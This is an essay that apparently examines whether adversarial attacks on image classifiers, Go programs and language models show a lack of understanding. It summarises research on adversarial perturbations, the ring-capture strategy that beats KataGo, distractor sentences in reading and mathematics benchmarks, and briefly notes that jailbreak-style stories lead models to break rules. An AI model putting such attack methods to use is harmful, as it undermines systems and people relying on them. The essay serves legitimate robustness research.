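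Stephen Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map of dependencies, with arrows running from each thing to whatever it affects. A mechanic with such a map can work on an engine she has never seen, because she can anticipate which changes in one part will affect the others and which will not. The ability to anticipate which changes will have no effect is the part relevant to adversarial perturbations.

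Wilkenfeld argued in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one can manipulate, and that practical effects determine which representations qualify. In *Muddy understanding* (2017), he argued that accuracy and ability are separate standards for assessing understanding. A state of understanding could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

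None of these accounts requires a correct answer in every possible case. Hills asks for similar cases, and Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, asks for the wider "range of conceivable conditions". If understanding required the right answer in every altered case, almost nobody would understand anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* makes a similar point about false beliefs. If understanding a subject required having no false beliefs about it, an expert with one mistaken belief on a minor point would not understand it. The entry also describes a seven- or eight-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child has grasped something about evolution.

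Even so, people do take back claims to understand. A student who gets a bad mark may say "I thought I understood this subject" rather than "I understood it until the exam". A bad enough failure changes what people say about earlier successes, as the three-step argument from failure requires.

### Altering the panda or altering the picture

These philosophers mostly discuss understanding why something happens, and an image classifier's labels do not answer why-questions. The labels can still count as answers to simple what-if questions, such as whether the animal in the picture would be a panda if it were sitting down. An attacker, however, changes the picture without changing the animal.

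The philosopher John Greco distinguishes what someone understands from the vehicle through which they understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a fuel gauge. A driver who looks at the gauge forms a belief about the fuel, and the gauge is only the vehicle. If someone tampered with the gauge, she would be wrong about the fuel however well she understood cars. An adversarial attack may likewise interfere only with the network's vehicle and leave its understanding intact. But a broken gauge no longer carries the information the driver needs, whereas the altered photograph still shows a panda, so the network answers wrongly despite receiving enough information to answer correctly.

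Researchers can test a language model by describing an altered case and asking about it, or by presenting the case itself, and the results can differ. Millière noted that models readily identify a far-fetched story as unusual when asked, yet the same sort of story can get them to break a rule. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, like Hills, hold that understanding requires knowledge that people can put to use, so a model that answers the direct question but mishandles the case meets only part of their requirement.

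How much an attack counts against understanding also depends on how we weight the cases. If every possible alteration counts equally, a failure that requires one precise pattern hardly affects the total. If important cases count for more, it matters whether anyone is looking for that pattern. Nobody is likely to attack the software that sorts a family's holiday photographs, but people attack spam filters every day. Go players look for their opponents' weaknesses, so it is harder to dismiss strong programs' failures against unusual play as irrelevant to the skill.

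### Normal conditions, masks and fake barns

An ability is usually an ability to do something in suitable conditions. A pianist can play a sonata even if she could not play it in boxing gloves. A defender of the network can argue that it recognises pandas in photographs taken and stored in the normal way, and that adding a pattern computed from the network's own parameters is like making the pianist wear the gloves.

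Philosophers similarly point out that a disposition can be masked without being removed. A wine glass packed in foam will survive a fall, but it is still fragile. The network's ability also seems to survive an attack, since the network labels the panda correctly again once the perturbation is gone. But the foam is separate from the glass and keeps the blow from reaching it, whereas a perturbation takes effect through the network's own way of processing images. If a glass survived every fall because it had been tempered, we would call it tough, not fragile but masked. So it matters whether the attack blocks the ability from outside or exposes a limit in the ability itself.

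In an example that Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976, a man drives through a district where, unknown to him, people have put up façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By luck, he looks at the only real barn and correctly thinks it is a barn. He is good at recognising barns, but many philosophers hold that he does not know this is one, because he would have thought the same about any of the façades. A network that correctly labels an ordinary photograph of a panda is in a similar position, because it would mislabel some very similar images.

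Duncan Pritchard thinks such surroundings do not rule out understanding. He imagines someone whose house has burned down and who could consult many sources, all but one of which give plausible but wrong explanations. By luck, she relies on the one that correctly blames faulty wiring. Pritchard and Hills hold that she understands why the house burned down even though she does not know why. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argued that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can undermine it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of how people judge such cases have given mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

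If Pritchard is right, the decoys around a photograph do not show that the network failed to understand it. On Grimm's view they might, but only if they are close enough in the relevant sense. Philosophers usually call a possibility close if it could easily have happened. Emily Sullivan, for instance, says that a driver knows a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right in close possible situations. The adversarial panda is close in the different sense that its pixel values are nearly the same as the original's. It could not easily have happened by chance, since someone had to compute it. But it could easily happen when an attacker is present, which makes it close in both senses, so on this view the same network could know what is in a photograph in one setting and not in another.

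### Changes that should never matter

An obvious reply is that these cases differ from adversarial examples. Boxing gloves make a sonata harder to play, and the façades look just like barns, but changing the brightness by one step does not make a panda any harder for a person to recognise. Someone who understands what a panda is should therefore ignore the change, just as someone who can add gets the same total whether the figures are in black or blue ink.

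Grimm's account supports this reply. A network that changes its answer in effect represents an animal's kind as depending on faint patterns of brightness, and no such dependence exists. Woodward's questions are about what would happen if someone changed things, and a pattern that merely accompanies the right answer, like the cat hair stuck to a dog, is a poor guide to that.

The reply is convincing as a claim about what it means to grasp a concept, but it is a very strict test if it requires that an irrelevant change never cause an error. Even a recogniser that makes very few mistakes on randomly altered pictures can misclassify a picture extremely close to the original.

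### How close the nearest error is

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how close. Suppose that the boundary between "panda" and every other label is flat, and that someone adds Gaussian noise to a clear photograph of a panda. This changes each pixel value by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part also has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are. If the network gets a share p of the noisy pictures wrong, the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error is

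d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For p = 1% it is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. If σ = 0.1 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance is 0.23.

The noise is far larger. If distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, as in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, noise in n values has a typical length of σ√n. For an image with 150,528 values, this is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. A network can therefore classify the image correctly under 99% of random changes of length 39 and still make an error at a distance of 0.23, nearly 170 times closer. Spread evenly, a change of 0.23 alters each value by about 15% of one brightness step. An image file cannot store a fraction of a step, but if every value carries equal weight, changing 15% of them by one full step in the right direction has the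 same effect.

Making the network more reliable moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. If the network gets only one noisy picture in a million wrong, the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.23 to 0.48. For that distance to reach 39, the length of typical noise, the error rate would have to be less than 1 in 10^32,000.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several image networks. For each test picture, they found the level of noise at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used a strong attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than the formula implies. The generally close match is consistent with the earlier finding that networks do not behave as a single linear function between an image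 and its adversarial version, because the formula depends only on where the label changes, not on how the network's scores vary along the way.

One test picture was a panda. Under noise with a typical length of about 31, a network mistook it for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at only 0.024, where the network labeled the picture "indri", a kind of lemur. The formula roughly estimates the distance, but the worst case can be much closer.

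Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy pictures also moved the errors farther from the original pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that such training hardly helped, but their noise was the same size as the attack, while Ford and colleagues used noise that could be many times larger.

No change in the boundary's shape would avoid the problem for the noisy pictures. A theorem about Gaussian noise implies that if a network gets 1% of them wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within 0.23 of an error, and a flat boundary is the best possible case. The theorem does not apply to the original photograph, which would be safe if all the errors lay in a distant shell around it. So we should expect networks like those tested to have an error close to a clear photograph, but a recogniser without one is possible.

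The calculation implies that anyone who knew how often a network fails in noise could have predicted roughly how close its nearest error would be, so finding the gibbon error should not further reduce their confidence in the network. A critic can answer that the errors in noise are bad enough, because someone who understands what a panda is should not mistake one for a poodle merely because the picture is grainy. That objection is reasonable, and Ford and colleagues note that networks do much worse than people on noisy images. But the attack is then only a particularly vivid way of finding an ordinary mistake, and ordinary mistakes are easier to measure and reduce.

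### Grades of understanding inside a model

All the tests so far judge a system by its answers. Beckmann and Queloz propose judging language models by their internal mechanisms instead, and they distinguish three grades of understanding.

The lowest grade is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different presentations of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and responds most strongly only when the bridge is the subject. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, rather than just accompanying mentions of the bridge.

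In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its training data left out all games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, but it still predicted legal moves in them. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity. To test what it would do if the board were different, they changed a disc in this internal record, and the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

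The highest grade is principled understanding, in which a model replaces a list of facts with a rule that produces them. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles, scoring each possible answer c to a + b by

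cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The right answer scores 1. With k = 1, however, 12 scores 0.998 when the right answer is 13. The network therefore combines five values of k, which make the angles turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

This mechanism shows why looking inside a network can be useful. The angle method works for every sum, so researchers who find it know which cases it covers without guessing from a sample of answers. They can also test all 12,769 possible sums directly, and if the network gets every one right, an attacker has no errors to find. A complete check like this isn't possible for photographs, because there are too many possible images.

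The evidence is strongest for small models with simple tasks. Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model can keep track of the open-ended world because it can keep track of an Othello board. They also found that large models rarely rely on a single good mechanism. For example, a version of Claude adds 36 and 59 by using one process to estimate the total at around 92 and others to work out the last digit. Near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb are enough, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board.

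A worse mechanism can also outweigh a good one. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms responded to the content. No attacker was involved, but an attack could work the same way, by strengthening a shallow mechanism until the model gets the altered case wrong despite having the means to get it right. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success does not show which kind of mechanism a model is using, and that whatever understanding it has cannot justify the trust we give to people who work from a few principles.

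### What would settle the question

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would assess understanding by a system's answers rather than its internal mechanisms. They hold that we judge people's inner models by the inferences they can make, rather than judging the inferences by the models. On their account, a system that reliably gave right answers would not be disqualified by a jumble of mechanisms, and an elegant circuit could not make up for wrong answers. A single adversarial image would count very little against a network's understanding, but wrong answers across a wide range of important what-if questions would count heavily.

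Adversarial attacks are stronger evidence against understanding on Grimm's account. A single misread photograph could be an accident, but if an attacker can reliably change the label by adding faint patterns, the network is treating the kind of animal as dependent on something irrelevant. That is decisive evidence that it has this dependence wrong, although it may have others right. Hills is concerned with reasons, so jailbreaks test her requirement better than altered images of pandas do. The clearest evidence of failure would be a model that can explain why a rule exists but cannot apply that reason when the same request is worded differently.

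For Wilkenfeld, no single result could settle whether a system understands, because a system may represent something accurately without being able to do much with the representation, or do a great deal with one that is partly wrong. Which practical effects count would also depend on whether the network sorts holiday photographs or has to withstand attackers.

Beckmann and Queloz would ask which mechanism produced the answer. Finding a good circuit in a model shows that the model is capable of a certain grade of understanding, but not that it used that circuit on a particular occasion. To settle a case such as the panda, researchers would have to trace how the network processed both the original and the altered picture, and find out whether the attack overrode a mechanism for recognising pandas or whether the network never had one.

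## Whether attacks break the skill itself

An attack on an image network may exploit only how the network takes in pictures, and a jailbreak may exploit only a model's weak adherence to its rules. Games offer a test that avoids both possibilities. A program that plays the board game Go receives the exact position of every stone rather than a picture of the board, and it takes no requests from its opponent, who can only make legal moves. If the program still loses to a player far below its level, the fault is most likely in what it has learned about Go.

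### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

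Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The first version won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules Go programs use. A simple restriction on passing stopped it. The next version won by capturing stones, which is a central part of the game. It won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, when a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

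The attacking program plays badly. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked at about a novice's level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its strategy works only against opponents with a particular weakness. An expert on the team learned the strategy from records of the program's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. Others have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way.

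### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker first places a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones join up in a ring. The attacker then slowly closes in on the ring from outside.

For most of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might find a saving move. KataGo instead plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, and often until the move before.

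The ring itself seems to cause the error. The researchers made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change hardly affected the score and did not affect which groups were safe or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently, so, as with the panda, the program reacted to a change that should not have mattered.

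More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. 500,000 visits were enough for it to find a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that does not generalise to larger groups. Counting a group's liberties by moving from stone to stone illustrates how a local method could fail on a ring. This gives the right total on a line of stones, where the count comes to an end, but someone who doesn't notice the starting point on a ring will go round again and count the same liberties twice.

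### What retraining should show

This failure has at least three possible explanations. KataGo may lack the concept of a safe group and rely on a substitute that gives the same answers except on rings. It may have an incomplete version of the concept that doesn't cover rings, because they are rare in ordinary games. Or it may have the whole concept but fail to apply it when something else in the position interferes, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence.

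Retraining can help to tell these apart. A child who knows what multiplication is but has one wrong entry in her times table only needs to correct that entry. A child who has memorised the table without knowing what multiplication is can correct the entry too, but will still fail at 7 × 13. A child who wasn't paying attention needs no new facts, and learning to concentrate in arithmetic may also improve her spelling.

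If KataGo has the concept but with a gap, training on some rings should protect it against other rings, and attackers would need a different trick. If the concept is missing, KataGo should learn the rings it has seen but fail on slight variations. If the problem is distraction, practice with one kind of distraction should help with others.

In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring.

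Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and retrained KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means it works outwards from neighbouring points, so they used the new program to test whether that design caused the vulnerability.

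| Program under attack | How the attacker won | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Luring it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
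| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on, and they made new attacks less reliable. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But most of the effective new attacks still used rings. The differences between the rings were subtle to people and made them no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn. We would expect this if the programs lack the concept, or at least the part of it that would cover every ring.

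The transformer's defeat suggests that convolution is not the main cause. The researchers instead suspect training a program against itself, since the opponent then has the same weaknesses. They also mention a hybrid of the convolutional and transformer designs, which other researchers found more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

KataGo may simply need training on more rings. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so even nine rounds covered only a few kinds. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection might work. If it did, that would show that KataGo's design can learn the concept these versions lacked.

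People still rely on KataGo for ordinary games. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) used the May 2024 network, which lost 56% of games in the table, to classify 200,000 positions from strong players' games as winning or losing. This is reasonable because nobody in those games was trying to build rings that would fool KataGo, and whatever the network uses in place of the full concept is usually good enough.

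### Sentences that only look like answers

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) had looked for the same kind of fault in programs that read. They designed their attack to reward systems with "real language understanding". Programs at the time could answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs almost as well as people. Jia and Liang added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. They added a sentence about a different man in a made-up "Champ Bowl", and the program gave that man's name as the answer.

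The study tested sixteen programs and a group of people. The scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Paragraphs | Average of sixteen programs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With the most damaging of up to five added sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| With one added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |

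The middle row exaggerates how much the attack affected people. If people answer up to five versions of a question and only the worst answer counts, ordinary slips will lower their score. Only 27.3% of people's new mistakes came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four programs that Jia and Liang examined closely. With a randomly chosen sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost almost 29. Each human answer was a majority vote among three people, which gave humans some advantage, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

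These reading programs missed differences that mattered, such as a changed name or date, whereas the network that labeled an image a gibbon reacted to a difference that did not matter.

Jia and Liang then retrained one program on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, it scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a version without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names. If it had merely been distracted before, the extra training should have helped it ignore irrelevant sentences wherever they appeared. More likely, it had never learned to distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that shares words with it. The training examples were very uniform, though,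 so a program could do well on them without learning the distinction. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reports that other researchers later made the added sentences more varied to prevent this.

### Success without the argument

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) found that BERT scored well on a test of reasoning but lacked a concept the test was meant to require. BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. Each question gave a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and BERT had to choose the assumption that made the reason support the claim. For example, "it is raining" supports "you should take an umbrella" if getting wet is bad, but not if getting wet is good.

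BERT's best score was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. People averaged 79.8% without training and 90.9% with it. Niven and Kao were suspicious because many of the questions required knowledge of the world that nobody had supplied. They found that the wording of the assumptions often gave the answer away. In 64% of the questions, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. When they trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claims or the reasons, it still reached 71%.

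Niven and Kao then added a second version of every question, with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped. Each telltale word now pointed to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

This is hard to dispute as a description of that trained version of BERT, because its success disappeared entirely without the shortcut. But BERT had learned the task from only 1,210 examples in which the shortcut worked, so the result does not show what it could have learned from better ones.

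The programs in both studies are long out of date, but matched pairs are still a good way to test for a concept. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) used them to test a language model that plays Go. The model had to decide whether a move would put a group in atari, leaving it with exactly one liberty. Each of the 1,000 pairs showed the same move in two positions, which differed by a local change that made the move atari in only one of them. The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and answered "atari" for both in 58.1%.

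The pairs show that the model mostly responds to signs that a group is short of liberties and does not reliably work out whether exactly one is left, which even a beginner who knows what atari means can check by counting. Taken alone, its 72.7% accuracy on positions where the move really was atari might look like a rough grasp of the idea.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics

Researchers have tested current language models with distracting sentences mainly in mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added a clause to school word problems that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was small. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The models still struggled after seeing several worked examples of the same question. The researchers concluded that the models were probably matching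 patterns rather than reasoning, and the study became standard evidence for the claim that language models do not understand mathematics.

Some of the altered problems may have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a repeat of the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original altered problems were not public, so a language model wrote 945 similar ones, and accuracy again fell sharply. A different model then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, the three models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

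In one rejected clause, from a problem about a basketball player's points, officials later ruled that three of his baskets were worth two points instead of three. Someone who adjusts the total has reasoned sensibly. GPT-4o, one of the models in the original study, also handled the clauses that passed, so the difference cannot be due only to progress since 2024. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, have separately challenged the original conclusions on statistical grounds.

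The weak point of the repeat is that a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant. If language models make the same mistakes about relevance, the filter would remove the problems that reveal those mistakes. When a second model acted as judge, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the losses could still be due to chance. This makes shared mistakes a less likely explanation. Giving the rejected problems to people would test this directly. If most people ignored the extra clause, the original criticism would regain much of its force.

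Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any problem. They settled on three: general financial advice, a piece of trivia about cats, and a question hinting at a wrong answer. They tested these on DeepSeek R1 with 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% on the original problems and 4.5% when they counted a problem as wrong if R1 missed it with any of the three sentences added. For a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. None of the sentences caused errors on the problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME.

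The combined figures count an attack as successful if any of three tries produces an error. If R1 has a 1.5% chance of error on each try and the errors are independent, three tries at an unaltered problem would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives about 8.2% for the smaller model. Both are close to the reported results. The figures for single sentences are better evidence. The strongest sentence doubled R1's error rate, a difference of three or four problems out of 225, while another had no effect. The sentences did make R1 write more than one and a half times its usual length in 28% of cases, which suggests that they distracted it even when it got the answer right.

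Rajeev and colleagues state that people ignore such additions, but neither they nor Mirzadeh and colleagues report human scores. Jia and Liang's results suggest that adding a sentence that only looks relevant lowers people's scores only slightly on a reading test. That may not hold for arithmetic, where an extra number is often there for a reason.

Results differ greatly between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in thirteen ways, mostly by changing how the text was presented. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its performance on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open-weight models lost far more, and some scored zero on certain alterations. However, all the models performed fairly well when the wording was substituted, so the large losses may have more to do with how models take in text, as when they miscount the r's in "strawberry", than with their mathematical ability.

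Small models still do badly when a problem contains irrelevant sentences. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used problems in Bengali, the score of one 3-billion-parameter model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, and models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) looked inside a small reasoning model and found that it gave much more weight to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the model being distracted, but a model that can't tell which facts matter would also give weight to the wrong ones.

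Retraining could again help to decide, and *Seirênes* (2026) has a suitable design. It trains models on mathematics problems with misleading hints, then tests them on different alterations, including irrelevant sentences in questions about science and other subjects. If the mathematics training also made a model better at ignoring irrelevant sentences in science questions, distraction would be the better explanation. If it helped only with the kind of sentence used in training, as happened with Jia and Liang's program, the model would probably lack a general grasp of what is relevant to a question.

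## Whether small image changes can fool people too

People know what pandas are, so if changes as small as the one that made the network label the panda a "gibbon" could also fool people, the network's error would be poor evidence that it lacks understanding. Mitchell and others assumed that such changes do not affect people. Experiments since 2018 have tested this assumption, and the results depend heavily on how large the change is and what kind of network was used to design it.

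### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, turned the assumption into a refutable claim. They took a photograph of bananas and changed each pixel value by at most 1% of the range from black to white. Depending on the pattern they added, ResNet-50, a standard image network, labelled the bananas a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of this size will make a person see the bananas as a crocodile.

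To refute the claim, a researcher would have to show people the altered picture in the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and ask them to choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The conditions don't specify how many viewers would have to choose "crocodile", though a few mistakes would presumably not be enough.

Wichmann and Geirhos exclude three kinds of picture that people get wrong. Hard images, such as an unaltered photograph of an animal that blends into its background, show only that people make mistakes. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, have two reasonable readings from the start. Visual illusions, such as the wire-frame cube that seems to flip between two orientations, depend on a particular arrangement of shapes. An adversarial attack can start from any picture and aim at any wrong label, but nobody knows how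 to turn an arbitrary photograph into an illusion by changing it slightly.

This is a fair reading of the formal definition, but it means the conjecture covers only one way vision can fail. An illusion that works on nearly everyone is also a systematic error, and it often persists even when people know about it.

They believe the conjecture mainly because people recognise objects largely by shape, and tiny pixel changes can't alter an outline much. They admit that "strictly speaking the answer is unknown", although elsewhere in the article they list human vulnerability to adversarial examples as a myth.

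### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had earlier looked for an effect under conditions that made one much easier to find. They relied on transfer from neural networks to people, since a brain has no gradients that an attacker can use. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because an attack that works on many networks is more likely to work on one it wasn't designed for. They also gave each network a simulated retina, a first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack could use only details a person could see.

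Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns that limited further processing. They then chose between the two labels in a pair, which was cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, enough for people to notice.

Any pattern this strong might cause mistakes simply by degrading the image. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped pattern contains the same marks at the same strength, but they no longer line up with the animal or vegetable underneath. On two networks not used to design the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, and the flipped ones at most 1.5%.

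People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Accuracy was lower with the upright version in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person working on one pair of labels. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Several of the same researchers worked on that paper, and its first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants. The upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

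A second test in the 2018 study gave people no correct option. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of labels, people chose the label the researchers had targeted more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically reliable when they answered slowly.

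Wichmann and Geirhos object that these conditions are far from ordinary vision. People got about a quarter of the answers wrong, where guessing would get half wrong, and the pictures extended well beyond the centre of their vision. The labels were also closely related, such as cat and dog, which already look somewhat alike, unlike a banana and a crocodile. Elsayed and colleagues themselves say that their pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

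More time did not remove the effect entirely. When 50 people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they got 13.5% wrong with upright perturbations and 8.9% wrong with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that the upright perturbations may have covered the parts of the picture that best distinguish a cat from a dog, which could also explain some of the original effect.

### Choosing the more cat-like omelette

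A person who clearly sees an omelette in a picture will say so, even if a faint pattern has made it very slightly more like a cat. To detect such a slight influence, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck, so people could choose either version without contradicting what the photograph obviously showed.

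The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. Across these sizes, the 389 participants chose the version the networks favoured between 55% and 57% of the time. At 2 steps they chose it 52% of the time, and the difference from 50% was too consistent to be chance. A network that was not used to design the attack made the corresponding choice 85.3% of the time.

Two steps out of 255 is 0.8% of the range, which is within the limit of the crocodile conjecture. People are therefore slightly sensitive to changes of this size, but a two-point preference between two pictures of an omelette is a much weaker effect than seeing a crocodile. When the researchers showed single pictures and asked what was in them, people made few errors even at 16 steps.

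Dujmović and colleagues, who criticised Zhou and Firestone's study of "bagel" and "pinwheel" patterns, give a reason to be careful with small effects like these. They found that agreement between people and networks also depended on which algorithm made the images and what data the network had learned from. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams were not the target of this criticism, but they also gave people only two options. Someone asked which of two omelettes is more like a cat may pick the one with a slightly furry texture, without seeing anything cat-like in it.

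The design addresses part of this criticism, because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on whether the question mentioned cats or trucks. They were therefore not just picking the more distorted picture. If the attack added a furry texture, people and networks did respond to the same thing, even if people gave it much less weight. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly conclude that both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. In another experiment, people preferred perturbations from a transformer-style network to those from a convolutional one. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, which fits the idea that people rely on shape.

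### Attacks designed with adversarially trained networks

Much larger effects appeared when researchers changed the kind of network used to design the attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 with those from adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds in the centre of their vision, with no masking pattern afterwards, then chose from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

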